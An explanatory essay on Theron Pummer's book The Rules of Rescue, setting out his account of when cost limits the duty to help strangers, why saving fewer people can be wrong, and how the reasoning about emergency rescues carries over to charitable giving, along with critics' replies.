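# Theron Pummer's The Rules of Rescue: its argument about helping strangers, and its reception

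## What the book asks and how cost limits the duty to help

Theron Pummer's *The Rules of Rescue* is a book of moral philosophy about when people must help strangers, and when they must help more strangers rather than fewer. Pummer is a professor at the University of St Andrews. Oxford University Press published the 253-page book in New York on 23 January 2023, and it is free to download. Philosophers who write on this subject usually start from emergencies in which someone nearby is drowning or trapped in a burning building. Pummer asks how far the moral rules for such emergencies also apply to deciding whether to give money to a malaria charity.

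The modern debate begins with Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), written in November 1971, when some nine million refugees from East Bengal were short of food and shelter. Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. You ought to wade in, because muddy clothes hardly matter next to a death. Singer used the case to illustrate the principle that if you can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, you ought to do it. The principle makes no exception for victims who are far away, or for cases where many other people could help. So Singer concluded that we ought to give to famine relief the money we would spend on clothes to look well dressed, and that keeping it is wrong, though most people would call it merely ungenerous. Singer also held a stronger version, which excuses you only if helping would sacrifice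 something of *comparable* moral importance. It requires you to give until giving more would cause you and your dependents about as much suffering as it would prevent.

Pummer read Singer's article in 2002 and started giving to charities like Oxfam. In an interview for the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight*, he describes a later discovery that was just as important for the book. In 2010 he came across Giving What We Can, which provided estimates of the cost-effectiveness of various health programmes, and saw that the money that saves one person in one place might save ten or a hundred in another. Singer's pond example doesn't address this difference, because it has only one child to save. Someone with money to give has to decide both whether to give it and where. Perhaps they may keep the money, but may not give it to a charity that does a tenth as much good as another.

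Pummer defines effective altruism as the project of using time, money and other resources to help others the most, and an effective altruist as someone who engages in that project to a significant degree. He does not base his defence of the project on act consequentialism, the view that you must always do whichever available act has the best outcome. That view would quickly justify the project, since it requires you to help others the most, at least when nothing better is available. Pummer rejects it because it also requires you to give up your legs, or your life, whenever that would have the best outcome, and to harm, lie and steal on the same terms. A defence based on it would also be useless to the many other people who reject it.

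Pummer calls his view "theoretically minimal" and thinks that contractualists and virtue ethicists could accept it equally well. He himself leans toward something like W. D. Ross's pluralism, which holds that we have several basic duties (to help, to keep promises, not to harm) that often conflict and that we have to weigh against each other. On Pummer's view, the reason to help is that a particular person will otherwise suffer serious harm, not that helping makes the outcome better overall.

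### Clean cases

Real rescues involve many facts that could affect whether you must help. The man in the water may be your cousin, a lifeguard may be ten yards away, you may have knocked the man in yourself, or you may have spent all of last week pulling people out of rivers. If you judge that you must save him, it is hard to tell which of these facts explains your judgement.

Pummer's remedy is the clean case, an imagined case that sets aside every complication except the factor being tested. It works like a controlled experiment. A botanist testing a fertiliser grows two beds of seedlings with the same soil, light and water, and feeds only one of them. Similarly, a philosopher testing whether cost matters describes two rescues that differ only in what they would cost the rescuer. If helping seems obligatory in one and optional in the other, the cost must be making the difference. Some of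 the stipulations are quite artificial. For instance, Pummer often has to suppose that this is the only chance you will ever have to help a stranger, because other chances might affect the verdict.

These thought experiments rely on the reader's moral reactions, so a reader who reacts differently will get less from them, as Igneski remarks in a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

### Requiring and permitting reasons

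The book's argument relies mainly on two kinds of consideration. One is a requiring reason, which counts towards making an act morally required. You have a strong requiring reason to act if a stranger will die unless you do, and a weaker one against an act if it would bruise somebody's arm. Pummer uses these examples in a later article, *Compensated altruism and moral autonomy* (2025), to show how requiring reasons combine. If you can save the stranger only by bruising a third person's arm, the reason to save outweighs the reason not to bruise, and you are morally required to save the stranger unless some other consideration is relevant.

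A permitting reason can stop requiring reasons from making an act wrong, but it doesn't count toward making any act required.

On Pummer's account, an act is wrong when there is more requiring reason overall to do some alternative and no sufficiently strong permitting reason to do the act instead.

In the Costless Rescue case, a boulder is rolling towards a stranger, and you can stop it by kicking a log, at no cost to yourself. There is far more requiring reason to kick the log than to do nothing, since a life depends on it. There is no permitting reason to do nothing, since you lose nothing by kicking. So doing nothing is wrong.

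In Costly Rescue, saving the stranger means losing your legs. The stranger's life is still at stake, so the requiring reason to save them is as strong as before. But you now also have a permitting reason to do nothing rather than save them, and losing your legs is bad enough to make that reason sufficient. Doing nothing is therefore not wrong. Saving the stranger is not wrong either, because you have no more requiring reason to stand by than to save them.

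Weighing your legs against the stranger's life on a single scale can't explain why you may choose either. If your legs outweighed the life, giving them up would be wrong, when in fact it would be heroic. If the two balanced exactly, any small addition to the stranger's side would settle the matter, so you would have to give up your legs if the rescue also saved the stranger's hat. Neither result is believable. For the choice to stay open after such a small addition, there must be a consideration that can defeat a requirement without creating one.

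The words "rather than" in the test also matter, because a permitting reason applies to a pair of options. The prospect of losing your legs permits you to save nobody rather than save the stranger, but it doesn't permit a third option in which you would lose your legs just as surely and help no one.

### How large must the cost be?

Muddy clothes are too little and legs are enough. Two simple proposals try to say where the line falls between them.

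On the multiplier view, you must help only if the help is at least a fixed number, *M*, times as great as your loss. If *M* is 1, you must help whenever the stranger would gain at least as much as you would lose, which is close to Singer's stronger principle. A larger *M* lets you give your own interests extra weight. Suppose, for illustration, that losing your legs is a tenth as bad as dying. Then *M* must be more than 10 for you to be allowed to keep your legs in Costly Rescue, so let *M* be 20.

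The factor of 20, chosen to suit cases about legs, is far too generous when the stakes are small. It would let you refuse a one-hour headache even if accepting it would spare a stranger nineteen hours of equally bad headache, which seems mean. When the stakes are large, the view may also be too harsh, since you would have to die if that would save enough strangers.

The absolute-limit view handles small harms better. It limits how much anyone must bear. You may refuse to bear more than that, however much good you would do, but you must accept any harm below the limit if it prevents a greater harm to someone else. An hour of headache is well below the limit, so you must accept it to spare the stranger nineteen hours. But suppose the limit is a year of severe pain, and someone could undergo 360 days of it to spare a stranger 370. Those 360 days are below the limit and would prevent more pain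 than they involve, so the view implies that this person must suffer for nearly a year to achieve a net saving of ten days, which hardly anyone would believe.

One could combine the proposals, or let the multiplier rise with the size of the cost, so that it is near 1 for a headache and large for the loss of a limb. This fits the examples better, but only because it has been adjusted to fit them. Pummer's argument does not need an exact formula. It requires only that some costs are clearly large enough to make it permissible not to help and others clearly are not, and he accepts a blurred boundary between them.

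### Permitting reasons that do not come from cost

Pummer holds that permitting reasons can come from your autonomy as well as from cost to your well-being. Suppose a stranger will die without one of your kidneys, and giving it would, all things considered, leave you no worse off. It still seems that you may refuse, even though there is no overall cost to appeal to. But if the stranger needed only an aspirin from your pocket, and giving it would also leave you no worse off, refusing seems plainly wrong. Pummer explains verdicts like the one about the kidney with autonomy-based permitting reasons, which come from your interest in determining how your own life unfolds. What happens to your body is a much larger part of how your life unfolds than what happens to your aspirin, so any permitting reason you have to keep the aspirin is far too weak to justify letting the stranger die.

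The 2025 article examines in more detail what makes these reasons strong or weak, using cases in which helping would benefit the helper. In one, you can spend your working life in medicine or in music. Medicine would save many lives and, because of the money, would be better for you overall. Pummer thinks you may still choose music, because the two lives contain very different things worth valuing and the choice between them is yours. On what he calls the Feature Choice View, you have an autonomy-based permitting reason to choose between options if and only if they differ in their valuable features, at least where nobody's rights stand in the way. The reason is stronger the more the options differ and the more you favour what your chosen option offers.

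In a variation, two careers are identical except that you wear red-tinted glasses at work in one and green in the other, and you do not care which. The green career saves many lives. Although the choice affects decades of your life, it would be absurd to claim a right to the red glasses, so the length of time at stake is not what matters. A passion for clean shoes could not excuse you from saving the child in Singer's pond either, because on this view strong feeling cannot make up for a trivial difference between the options.

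The 2025 article also limits how far autonomy can justify choices about charity. A mild preference for music over medicine can be enough to permit you to pursue music yourself instead of saving a distant life, but a mild preference that a stranger become a musician is not enough. So your autonomy and a slight fondness for music cannot justify paying for a stranger's trip to a music interview when the same money would save someone else. Without this restriction, autonomy would excuse almost any choice of charity, and little would remain of the book's claim about effectiveness. Pummer does not try to settle what autonomy-based permitting reasons ultimately rest on (rights over your body and property, or the value of having choices that morality leaves open), and critics have questioned the grounds of permitting reasons more generally.

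### From one rescue to a lifetime of them

Everything so far concerns a single occasion. If Singer was right to treat distant victims like the child in the pond, most people in rich countries have almost constant opportunities to save lives by giving. Pummer tests that step with a comparison he calls Pond v. Charity. These constant opportunities create a problem even if each rescue requires little sacrifice.

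Frequent NearPlus isolates this problem with a case in which every minute brings another stranger whom you can save for $3000. For many people, losing $3000 is a real loss but far smaller than losing their legs, and if the chance came once in a lifetime they would have to pay. If you apply the test minute by minute, you always have a strong requiring reason to save the new stranger and only a modest permitting reason not to, so you must pay each time. Someone with $60,000 in savings would have none left after twenty minutes. In the Blog of the APA interview, Pummer gives a version with time in place of money, in which every hour you can save a different stranger by giving up another hour. No single hour is worth a life, so you would never have an hour to yourself again.

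Pummer thinks that at some point you are permitted to stop rescuing people. If so, something about the earlier or later rescues must affect what you have to do now. It could either weaken the requiring reason to help or strengthen the permitting reason not to.

Pummer holds that each person you could save is a separate source of moral pressure, whose strength does not depend on how many others you have helped. If you have already saved twenty strangers, the twenty-first will still die without help, as the first would have, and did not benefit from the earlier rescues. This conflicts with the natural view, expressed by people who have given a lot, that the next appeal has less of a claim on them.

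Costless Rescue tests the weakening view. Suppose that after a hundred rescues that each demanded a large sacrifice, you could save one more person by kicking a log. You would obviously have to do it, so the requiring reason cannot have disappeared. A defender of the weakening view could reply that the reason shrinks without ever quite vanishing, and that a faint requiring reason is enough when helping involves no sacrifice. That reply looks worse when requiring reasons conflict. If the reason to save a life had become faint, a fairly minor promise, such as one to return a book by noon, could outweigh it, and it would be *wrong* for the veteran rescuer to break the promise in order to save somebody. A long record of rescues might reasonably entitle a person to rest, but it could hardly make it wrong for them to save another life.

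Pummer says that the sacrifices you make for others over your life amplify your permitting reason not to make another, while the requiring reason to save the next stranger stays the same. Eventually even $3000 or an hour is enough to justify declining, though exactly when that happens may be vague. If helping requires no sacrifice and doesn't interfere with anything you have reason to choose, there is no permitting reason to amplify, so the veteran must still kick the log.

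### Having done enough

On one view, only the sacrifices you have already made count, so you may decline to help now if you have *already done enough*. The drawback is that this requires everyone to make their sacrifices early. Two sisters might each give the same large amount over their lives, one between the ages of 25 and 45, the other between 45 and 65. If only past sacrifices count, the first sister may stop giving at 45, while the second acts wrongly for the twenty years before she starts, even though by 65 neither has done more than the other.

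Pummer therefore counts future sacrifices along with past ones. You may decline to help now if you reasonably expect that you will have done enough over your whole life. You can give early, give later, or spread your giving out.

The expectation of helping later must be reasonable, which takes more than intending to be generous at 60. A person who has put off helping every year since leaving university has poor grounds for expecting to start, and so cannot rely on that expectation. Someone who has good grounds but then dies young is in a different position. Pummer cautiously says that, at the least, a person who reasonably expects to have done enough need not sacrifice now in order to act as a morally conscientious person would. The 2025 article leaves open whether the amplification comes from what you will do or from what you could do. Pummer's example is a miser who could help enough over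 his life but never will. It seems better to say that the miser gets no amplification, because otherwise he could justify declining every rescue by pointing to others he will never perform.

Philosophers have long called beneficence an imperfect duty, meaning roughly that you must help people to some extent but have latitude about when and whom. Pummer accepts this latitude but rejects one explanation of it, that on most occasions there is no requiring reason to help, only a general obligation to do a fair amount over time. If your only chance ever to help anyone were to save a distant life by donating one dollar, you would surely have to donate. This suggests that the requiring reason is present in our world too, and that our countless opportunities to help amplify the permitting reasons that weigh against it.

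This leaves everybody under constant moral pressure, which some philosophers find objectionable in itself. Pummer replies that the pressure would be oppressive only if you also had to keep attending to it, justifying each refusal and apologising to everyone you did not help. On his view, there are also permitting reasons not to think about helping, so a person who reasonably expects to have done enough can spend the afternoon practising the violin without first working out why it is allowed.

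## Why saving one can be wrong when saving no one is permissible

The same donation can save more or fewer people depending on where it goes, so a donor faces a more complicated choice than whether to save one stranger. Before Pummer can argue that charity must be effective, he has to show that it matters how many people you save.

### Do the numbers count?

Suppose one boulder is rolling towards A and another towards B and C. All three are strangers, and you can stop either boulder without sacrificing anything, but you can't stop both. Pummer thinks you must save B and C. Most people would agree, but John Taurek denied it in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). Taurek imagined having a drug that could save either one person who needed all of it or five people who each needed a fifth. If all six were strangers, Taurek would toss a coin, which gives everyone the same chance of living.

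Taurek held that different people's losses do not add up to a larger loss, because nobody suffers the total. If the five die, each of them loses only one life. He also argued from a version of the case in which the person who needs the whole dose owns the drug. The owner may surely keep it, and Taurek thought that if the owner may prefer his own survival to that of five others, a third party may prefer the owner's survival too.

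Pummer's distinction between requiring and permitting reasons offers an explanation of why the owner may keep the drug: he has a permitting reason, because he would die if he gave it away. A third party handing out the drug loses nothing either way, so has no such permitting reason. The dangers to B and C give you two separate requiring reasons to stop the boulder that threatens them both, so Pummer doesn't need to claim that anyone suffers the combined harm.

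Frances Kamm and others have argued that tossing a coin is unfair to C. If only A and B were in danger, the reasons to save each would balance. If you may still toss a coin once C is in danger too, you decide exactly as you would if C were safe. A follower of Taurek can reply that C counts because C gets an even chance like everyone else. But that reply would also allow you to toss a coin if a million people were standing beside B, which is very hard to accept.

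The trouble with this argument is that very small additions also break ties. Suppose you can save either A's life, or B's life and C's finger. The two lives balance, so it looks as if you must let A die for the sake of a finger. The finger does count, even when lives are at stake. If you could save either B alone or both B and C's finger, with no sacrifice either way, it would be wrong to save only B.

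Pummer answers that C's finger adds to the requiring reason on B's side, but you also have a permitting reason to save A. He calls such reasons "individualist" because they come from what is at stake for A as a separate individual, not from any sacrifice you would make. This reason can offset a finger but not a second life, so you may save A's life rather than B's life and C's finger, but not rather than B's and C's lives.

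With larger groups, Pummer allows you to save 100 people rather than a different 101, though the difference is now a whole life. He doesn't allow you to save N people rather than a different 2N, whatever N is. A toy model shows how these verdicts can be consistent. Suppose each person in the smaller group supplies a permitting reason that can offset a fiftieth of a life, and that a finger is worth less than that. Then 100 people can offset two lives, which is more than the one life by which their group falls short. But N people can offset only N/50 lives, and a group half the size of the other falls short by N. The fraction is arbitrary (with this one, you would have to save 11 people rather than 10). For both verdicts to hold, the permitting reason must grow with the size of the smaller group, but more slowly than the requiring reason to save the larger.

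None of this applies if the 101 people include the 100. Saving the extra person then makes no one worse off, so no one's stake could justify saving only the 100.

### When the cost is the same either way

The book's central claim combines the idea that it matters how many people are saved with the idea that the duty to help is limited by how much a rescuer would have to sacrifice. Pummer argues for this claim with two simple cases.

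In Costly No-Conflict, you can do nothing, save A, or save both A and B. In Costly Conflict, you can do nothing, save A, or save B and C. In both cases, you would lose your legs if you saved anyone.

In both cases you may do nothing, because losing your legs is a large enough sacrifice that you aren't required to save even two people. But you would lose your legs in either rescue, so that sacrifice doesn't permit you to save one person instead of two. Since there is more requiring reason to save two, saving only one is wrong. In Costly Conflict you do have an individualist permitting reason to save A, but it is too weak to make saving one life rather than two permissible.

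Pummer argued this way about charity well before the book. In December 2014 he published a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, *Optional whether to give, therefore optional where to give?*, which grew into the article *Whether and where to give* (Pummer 2016). In the article, he challenged the common assumption that if it is up to you whether to donate some money, it is also up to you where to donate it. Suppose you have $6000 and could give it to a charity that would save one life with it, or to another that would save two. You may keep the money because $6000 is a significant loss. But you lose $6000 whichever charity you choose, so the loss can't justify choosing the charity that saves fewer people. If nothing else favours that charity, giving to it is wrong.

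Real donors often do have another reason to favour the less effective charity, such as a fondness for its work. Pummer thinks that going against such a preference is usually a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the money, while a second life is at stake. The permission to save 100 people rather than 101 suggests that a donor need not always find the very best charity when the alternatives help different people, but it does not extend to choosing a charity that saves half as many lives.

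Sinclair (2018), in *Are we conditionally obligated to be effective altruists?*, replied to this article and to related work by Joe Horton. Sinclair accepts that if you help at all you may have to help more, at least where people have claims to your help, meaning roughly that they could demand it on their own behalf. But this doesn't extend to every optional kindness. Plausibly, a drowning person has such a claim but a museum's future visitors don't, so choosing the less beneficial of two gifts to museums might wrong nobody. Sinclair also doubts that the argument always requires saving the greater number when different people are in danger.

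The restriction to claims does little to weaken the $6000 example, provided that distant people in danger of death have claims at all. The doubt about conflict cases is more serious, because the two charities save different people. If B dies in Costly No-Conflict, you have no excuse, because you could have saved B as well as A with no further sacrifice. In Costly Conflict, you can at least say that you were saving A. Pummer's conclusion about charities therefore depends on his argument against Taurek, and someone who finds the verdict in Costly No-Conflict obvious could still reject that conclusion.

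### The all or nothing problem

Joe Horton showed in *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017) that even Costly No-Conflict leads to trouble. Horton's own example involves two children and the loss of your arms, but the argument is the same for legs:

1. It is permissible to save no one.
2. It is wrong to save only A.
3. If one act is permissible and another is wrong, you ought to do the permissible one rather than the wrong one.
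4. So you ought to save no one rather than save only A.

Now imagine somebody who dislikes B. He would give up his legs for A, but he is not going to save both. The conclusion seems to imply that he ought to let A die as well, which would be worse for A and no better for B.

Benjamin Ferguson and Sebastian Köhler deny that saving one is wrong, as does Jin in a 2021 article. This view has some appeal if you think that permissible acts are always morally better than wrong ones, since saving A is surely better than saving no one. But that assumption is doubtful, because an act's wrongness can depend on what else you could have done. Derek Parfit discussed a similar case in 1982, in which you can save one or both of a man's arms at the same risk to yourself. He thought it would be "grossly perverse" to save only one. It seems at least as perverse to leave a second person to die when saving them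 too would require no further sacrifice from anyone.

There is some evidence that most people share this reaction. *Is it obligatory to donate effectively?* (Caviola and Schubert 2020) reported five preliminary studies of when people think it wrong to help less effectively, and Schubert and Caviola (2024) discuss the results in *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind*. When participants could save either a group of people or a larger group that included it, most said it would be wrong to save only the smaller group. When the choice was between two charities that differed in effectiveness, most said it would not be wrong to give to the less effective one or to give nothing. Other participants considered a pond where they could save either ten children or one other child, at no risk to themselves. They generally thought they had to save somebody, and were more likely than those asked about charity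 to say they had to save the larger group.

These results support the premise that saving only A is wrong in Costly No-Conflict. They fit less well with Pummer's claim about charities, since most participants accepted the assumption about whether and where to give that he rejects. The reason for the difference between the pond and the charities is unclear. Giving to charity costs money, and other donors could step in; Caviola and Schubert found that the presence of other possible helpers strongly predicted a weaker sense of obligation. Neither question closely matches Costly Conflict, in which you alone can help and would lose your legs in either rescue. Schubert and Caviola suggest that people object to the smaller rescue in overlapping groups because it is wasteful. If that is their only reason, the objection does not support a duty to save the greater number when the groups do not overlap.

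**Accepting the conclusion.** "You ought to save no one rather than save only A" might mean only that saving no one is permissible and saving only A is wrong. On that reading, the conclusion adds nothing to the premises and is harmless. But in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, Pummer (2019) thinks people find the conclusion implausible because they take it to imply the stronger claim that if you are not going to save both, you ought to save no one.

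Pummer's case Hot Death shows how bad the stronger conclusion is. You can press one button to save a hundred children, or a second button to save the same hundred and also prevent another child from losing a foot. Pressing either button drops you into a pit of red-hot coals, where you die in agony. You may press neither, but it seems wrong to press the first and let the other child lose a foot for no reason. The stronger conclusion then implies that a person who won't press the second button ought to let a hundred children die, which no one should believe.

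**Appealing to willingness.** Horton's solution is to make the permission to save no one depend on what you are willing to sacrifice. If you are unwilling to lose your legs for anyone, it is permissible to save no one. But if you are willing to lose them to save A, you can't use their loss to justify leaving B, so you ought to save both. If you refuse to save B as well, you ought at least to save A, the second-best option. Horton's view therefore doesn't encourage the person who dislikes B to let A die. For someone unwilling to save either, Horton accepts the awkward conclusion, since it discourages nobody who would otherwise have helped.

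Pummer raises two difficulties for Horton's view. First, it implies that nobody ever goes beyond the call of duty in helping others, because anyone who makes a sacrifice to help was willing to make it and so was required to. Horton can reply that the heroism lies in being willing at all, which Pummer concedes may be acceptable. Second, suppose two people keep their limbs and let the strangers die. One was torn, fully willing to make the sacrifice but also willing not to, and the other never considered it. Horton's view implies that only the torn person acted wrongly, and it is odd that a scrooge should be required to do less. Wang (2024), in *Conditional Obligation, Permissibility, and the All or Nothing Problem*, also argues that willingness to save cannot by itself settle whether a less than optimal rescue is wrong.

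**Appealing to motivation.** Tina Rulli proposes that whether you are justified in saving no one depends on why you hold back. Losing your legs may justify it if you hold back to keep them, but not if you would gladly have lost them and hold back only to avoid saving B. This fits the person who dislikes B quite well, but it helps less with someone who really is reluctant to lose their legs. For that person, saving no one is permissible and saving only A is still wrong, so the same argument would lead them to save no one. There is also a more general doubt about whether motives affect permissibility in this way. A man who rescues a child only for the reward does nothing wrong, though we may think less of him.

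Jeff McMahan has suggested that saving only A is wrong, because you ought to do something else instead, but not impermissible, because it is better than something you may do. Pummer finds it hard to see how an act could be both wrong and not impermissible, and thinks his own solution captures what attracted McMahan to the idea.

### Conditional permissibility

Pummer rejects the inference that if one option is permissible and another is wrong, you ought to choose the permissible one over the wrong one when you are not going to take the best option. The inference works in many ordinary cases. Suppose you may say something nice or say nothing, but it is wrong to say something nasty. If you are not going to say something nice, you ought to say nothing, because being nasty is worse than silence even with the nice remark set aside. But saving only A is wrong because you could have saved B too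 without any further sacrifice. Once we set that option aside, only saving A and saving no one remain, and saving A is not wrong in that comparison.

So an act can be wrong and still be conditionally permissible, meaning permissible given that you won't take some other option. Philosophers already accept similar conditional verdicts. Even gentle murder is wrong, but someone who is going to murder ought to do it gently rather than brutally. Likewise, it is wrong for the person who dislikes B to save only A, even if he announces that he won't save both. But it is false that, given what he won't do, he ought to let A die.

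Pummer and Daniel Muñoz developed this into a general account in *Supererogation and Conditional Obligation* (2021). To find out what is permissible given that you won't take certain options, you remove those options and apply the ordinary test for wrongness to the rest. Suppose you can save none, one, two or three strangers, where each larger group includes the smaller ones, and you would lose your legs in any rescue.

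| Options you are not going to take | Options left to compare | Permissible | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None excluded | Save 0, 1, 2 or 3 | 0 or 3 | 1 or 2 |
| Saving 3 | Save 0, 1 or 2 | 0 or 2 | 1 |
| Saving 2 or 3 | Save 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | Neither |
| Saving 0 | Save 1, 2 or 3 | 3 | 1 or 2 |

If you won't save three, you may save two, but saving one is wrong because you could save a second person without losing anything more. Saving one becomes conditionally permissible only when you won't save two or three. The last row of the table gives the duty to help effectively, under which you must save all three if you are going to save anybody.

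The word "if" can cause confusion here. In Costly No-Conflict, you ought either to save both people or to save no one. "Both or no one" can be rewritten as "if not both, then no one", which seems to bring back the unwelcome conclusion. But Pummer and Muñoz reach a conditional verdict by excluding some options and comparing only those that remain, and saving A is permissible in that comparison.

Wang argues that conditional permission is not enough. One objection is that it leaves someone who won't save both free to save either A or no one, when surely we would like them to save A. Pummer can agree that saving A is better and that there is more requiring reason to do it. But he can't say that they *ought* to do it without requiring them to give up their legs, which the permission to save no one rules out. If the rescue required no sacrifice, the same test would require them to save A, since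 there would be no permitting reason to do nothing. Both results seem right, and unlike Horton's solution, they don't depend on how willing anyone is.

### Wrong acts that deserve praise

It may still seem unfair to say that a person who gives up their legs for a stranger has done wrong, when another who walked away has not. Pummer answers that whether an act is wrong is separate from whether its agent deserves praise or blame for it. You can deserve praise for making a great sacrifice and blame for leaving someone else to die. If the praise outweighs the blame, you deserve praise overall, even though you acted wrongly.

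Pummer thinks that a wrong choice can deserve praise overall in Costly Conflict. If you lose your legs to save A when you could have saved B and C, you choose wrongly, but you do save someone who would otherwise have died. He thinks that saving only A in Costly No-Conflict does not deserve praise overall, even though in both cases you lose your legs, A lives, and one more person dies than had to. In Costly Conflict, saving B and C would have meant letting A die, so you had some reason for your choice. In Costly No-Conflict, you could have saved B as well as A, so letting B die achieved nothing. That shows a disregard for B's life that even a very large sacrifice for A does not make up for.

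Gifts to charity usually resemble Costly Conflict in this respect, since the less effective charity helps people whom the more effective one would not have reached. A donor who gives $6000 to save one person rather than two may therefore deserve praise overall, even if the gift is wrong. Someone who permissibly keeps the $6000 earns no praise for it.

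## Whether distance matters and how much a person must help over a life

Both charities in the $6000 example help people far away. To apply the rules for emergencies to charity, Pummer also has to compare distant people with someone in danger nearby. In Pond, a stranger is drowning in front of you, and saving them would cost you $6000. In Charity, nobody nearby is in danger, but you can give $6000 to a charity that saves one distant stranger for every $3000. In Pond v. Charity, you have both opportunities but only enough money for one, so you can do nothing, save the stranger in the pond, or save two distant strangers.

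Most of us would say you must save the stranger in Pond and may keep your money in Charity. In Pond v. Charity, it seems obvious that you may go to the pond, and walking past it to donate seems appalling. But suppose the charity's distance makes no moral difference. Then the case looks like Costly Conflict, because you lose the same amount in either rescue and one rescue saves twice as many people. It seems to follow that you must let the stranger drown.

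The book's price of $3000 per life is lower than current estimates. *Our Top Charities*, a list by the charity evaluator GiveWell last updated in September 2025, gives averages of $3500 to $5500 per life saved for its grants from 2022 to 2024. The two malaria charities on the list average $4000 and $5500. At these prices, $6000 saves between 1.1 and 1.7 people on average. At $5500 per life, Pond v. Charity is close to a choice between saving one person and saving one other, and the donation would have little claim to be the better rescue. GiveWell (2017) warns in its guide to cost-effectiveness that such figures are very rough and rest partly on educated guesses. For the moral question, it is simplest to keep the book's numbers and suppose that the donation would save two people.

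### Distance on its own

Pond and Charity differ in many ways besides distance, so comparing them can't show whether distance matters. Pummer's cases Near and Far differ only in distance. In both, you learn through your phone that a stranger is in danger, and you can use it to save them with the same sacrifice. You never see or hear the stranger, who is close to you in Near and a long way away in Far. If you must save the stranger in Near, it is hard to believe that a few thousand miles would make it permissible not to save the stranger in Far.

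Frances Kamm disagrees, and defends her view with her own pair of cases. In one, you alone see children drowning in a pond near you, and you can save one of them by putting $500 into a machine that triggers rescue equipment. In the other, you alone know that children are drowning in a distant part of the country, and putting $500 in the machine will save one of them. Kamm thinks your duty is stronger in the first case.

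Pummer objects that such pairs differ in more than distance. In this pair, you see the nearby children but only know about the distant ones, so a reader who feels more strongly bound to help the nearby ones may be reacting to the sight of a drowning child. Distant emergencies also bring to mind the countless other distant people who need help, and the prospect of having to make sacrifices for them again and again. If you learn the same things about both strangers by phone, and this is your only chance ever to help anyone, the duty to help the nearby stranger no longer seems stronger.

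Kamm offers a positive argument as well as cases. According to a University of Southampton guide to the debate with Singer, she argues that what is close "looms larger" for a human being than what is far away, that morality allows us to act from this perspective, and that if we do, we acquire strong duties to the people near us. The permission fits well with Pummer's permitting reasons, which also let you give your own life special attention. The duties are harder to accept in the phone cases, because a stranger two streets away whom you can't see or hear doesn't loom any larger than one in another country, unless you already think that distance matters.

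Pummer's conclusion about distance is provisional, because one pair of cases in which distance makes no difference can't prove that it never does. A single well-matched pair in which distance did matter would refute him, but he isn't aware of one, so he proceeds as if distance doesn't matter in itself. Someone who still thinks Near is more demanding than Far has a possible counterexample, and Pummer can do little more than ask them to reconsider the cases.

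### What else separates ponds from charities

A drowning stranger is much harder to ignore than a child with malaria in another country. This difference in salience probably explains a lot about what people do, and perhaps how much we should blame them for it. It is much less plausible that it affects whom you have to save. If two people are drowning and only one can shout, you have as much reason to save the quiet one.

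It also makes little difference that you are the only possible rescuer in Pond, while millions of people could give to the charity. If ten others were standing round the pond and none of them was going to help, the stranger would still die unless you acted. Nor does it matter much that governments and companies may have unjustly caused much distant poverty and may have the first duty to pay for relieving it. If someone pushed the stranger into the pond and now refuses to pull them out, you still have to do it.

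### Small chances for many people

A more promising difference is that you can nearly always identify the person you would save from a pond, while a donation usually gives many people a slightly better chance of living. By GiveWell's figures, preventive malaria medicine costs about $7 per child and about $4000 per life saved. Roughly 570 children therefore receive it for each child it saves, and no one can tell which child that was.

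Philosophers call this diffusion, and it comes in different forms. Compare three things you could do:

| What you could do | Chance for each person | Average number saved | Chance that you save no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help one person | 99% | 0.99 | 1% |
| Help 3000 people, whose chances are independent | 1/300 | 10 | Under 0.01% |
| Help 300 people, who will all live or all die together | 1/300 | 1 | 99.7% |

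In the second row, it is as if each of the 3000 people had a separate lottery ticket with a one in 300 chance of winning. You can't predict who will win, but the chance that all of them lose is (299/300)³⁰⁰⁰, or less than one in 20,000. In the third row, all 300 people share a single ticket.

Your help would improve each of the 3000 people's chance of living by just a third of a percentage point. On Pummer's view, this doesn't excuse you from helping, even if it seems to give each person only a weak claim on you. You can be practically certain that some of them will die if you do nothing and would have lived if you had helped. Those people have as much at stake as the stranger in the pond, and not knowing their names doesn't make their deaths any less bad for them.

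Of the three options in the table, only the third, which Pummer calls risky diffusion, can justify treating distant rescues differently from a rescue at a pond. It saves slightly more people on average than the option in the first row, so someone who cared only about averages would choose it over an almost certain rescue. But you can be nearly certain that your help will leave nobody better off. If the reason to help comes from what will happen to particular people without you, as Pummer thinks, it makes sense to treat this option differently from one that will almost certainly save somebody.

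Donating to a campaign to change a law is often like this, because the campaign will probably fail but would help a great many people if it succeeded. Donating to provide malaria medicine is closer to the second row. If each child's chance is independent, a $6000 donation at GiveWell's figure of $4000 per life saved has about a 22 percent chance of saving nobody, which is much higher than the chance of failing to save a child by wading into a pond. For someone who gives $60,000 over a lifetime, the chance of saving nobody falls below one in a million.

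There may still be risk in how a charity spends the money. Suppose it orders nets only in large batches, and each batch saves 300 people. Your gift may then make a difference only if it triggers another order. That is risky diffusion for you, but if all the donors refused to give on those grounds, there would be no nets. Repetition also matters, because a person who makes 300 separate gifts, each with a one in 300 chance of saving 300 people, has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Pummer judges so much else about helping over a whole life that it would be odd to consider each gift in isolation and excuse a person from making it.

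### Why you may still go to the pond

None of this explains why you may save the drowning stranger in Pond v. Charity, where the donation would certainly save two people. Pummer explains this with permitting reasons instead. A person who reasonably expects to have done enough over their life may stop thinking about opportunities to give and get on with something else. The drowning stranger interrupts them anyway. To donate instead, they would also have to *switch back on* to charitable giving and attend once more to all the distant people they could help, which is a burden on top of the $6000.

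The extra cost is surely small next to a life, and on its own it could not justify saving one person rather than two. But the lifetime features that strengthen your permitting reasons apply to it too. If *C* is the cost of saving the drowning stranger, *C+* the somewhat greater cost of donating, and *L* the effect of lifetime features, then the comparison is between *L* × *C* and *L* × *C+*. Suppose that switching back on is as bad for you as losing $500, and that *L* is 60. The extra cost then has the permitting force of a $30,000 loss in a once-in-a-lifetime rescue, which might well be enough to justify saving the one person.

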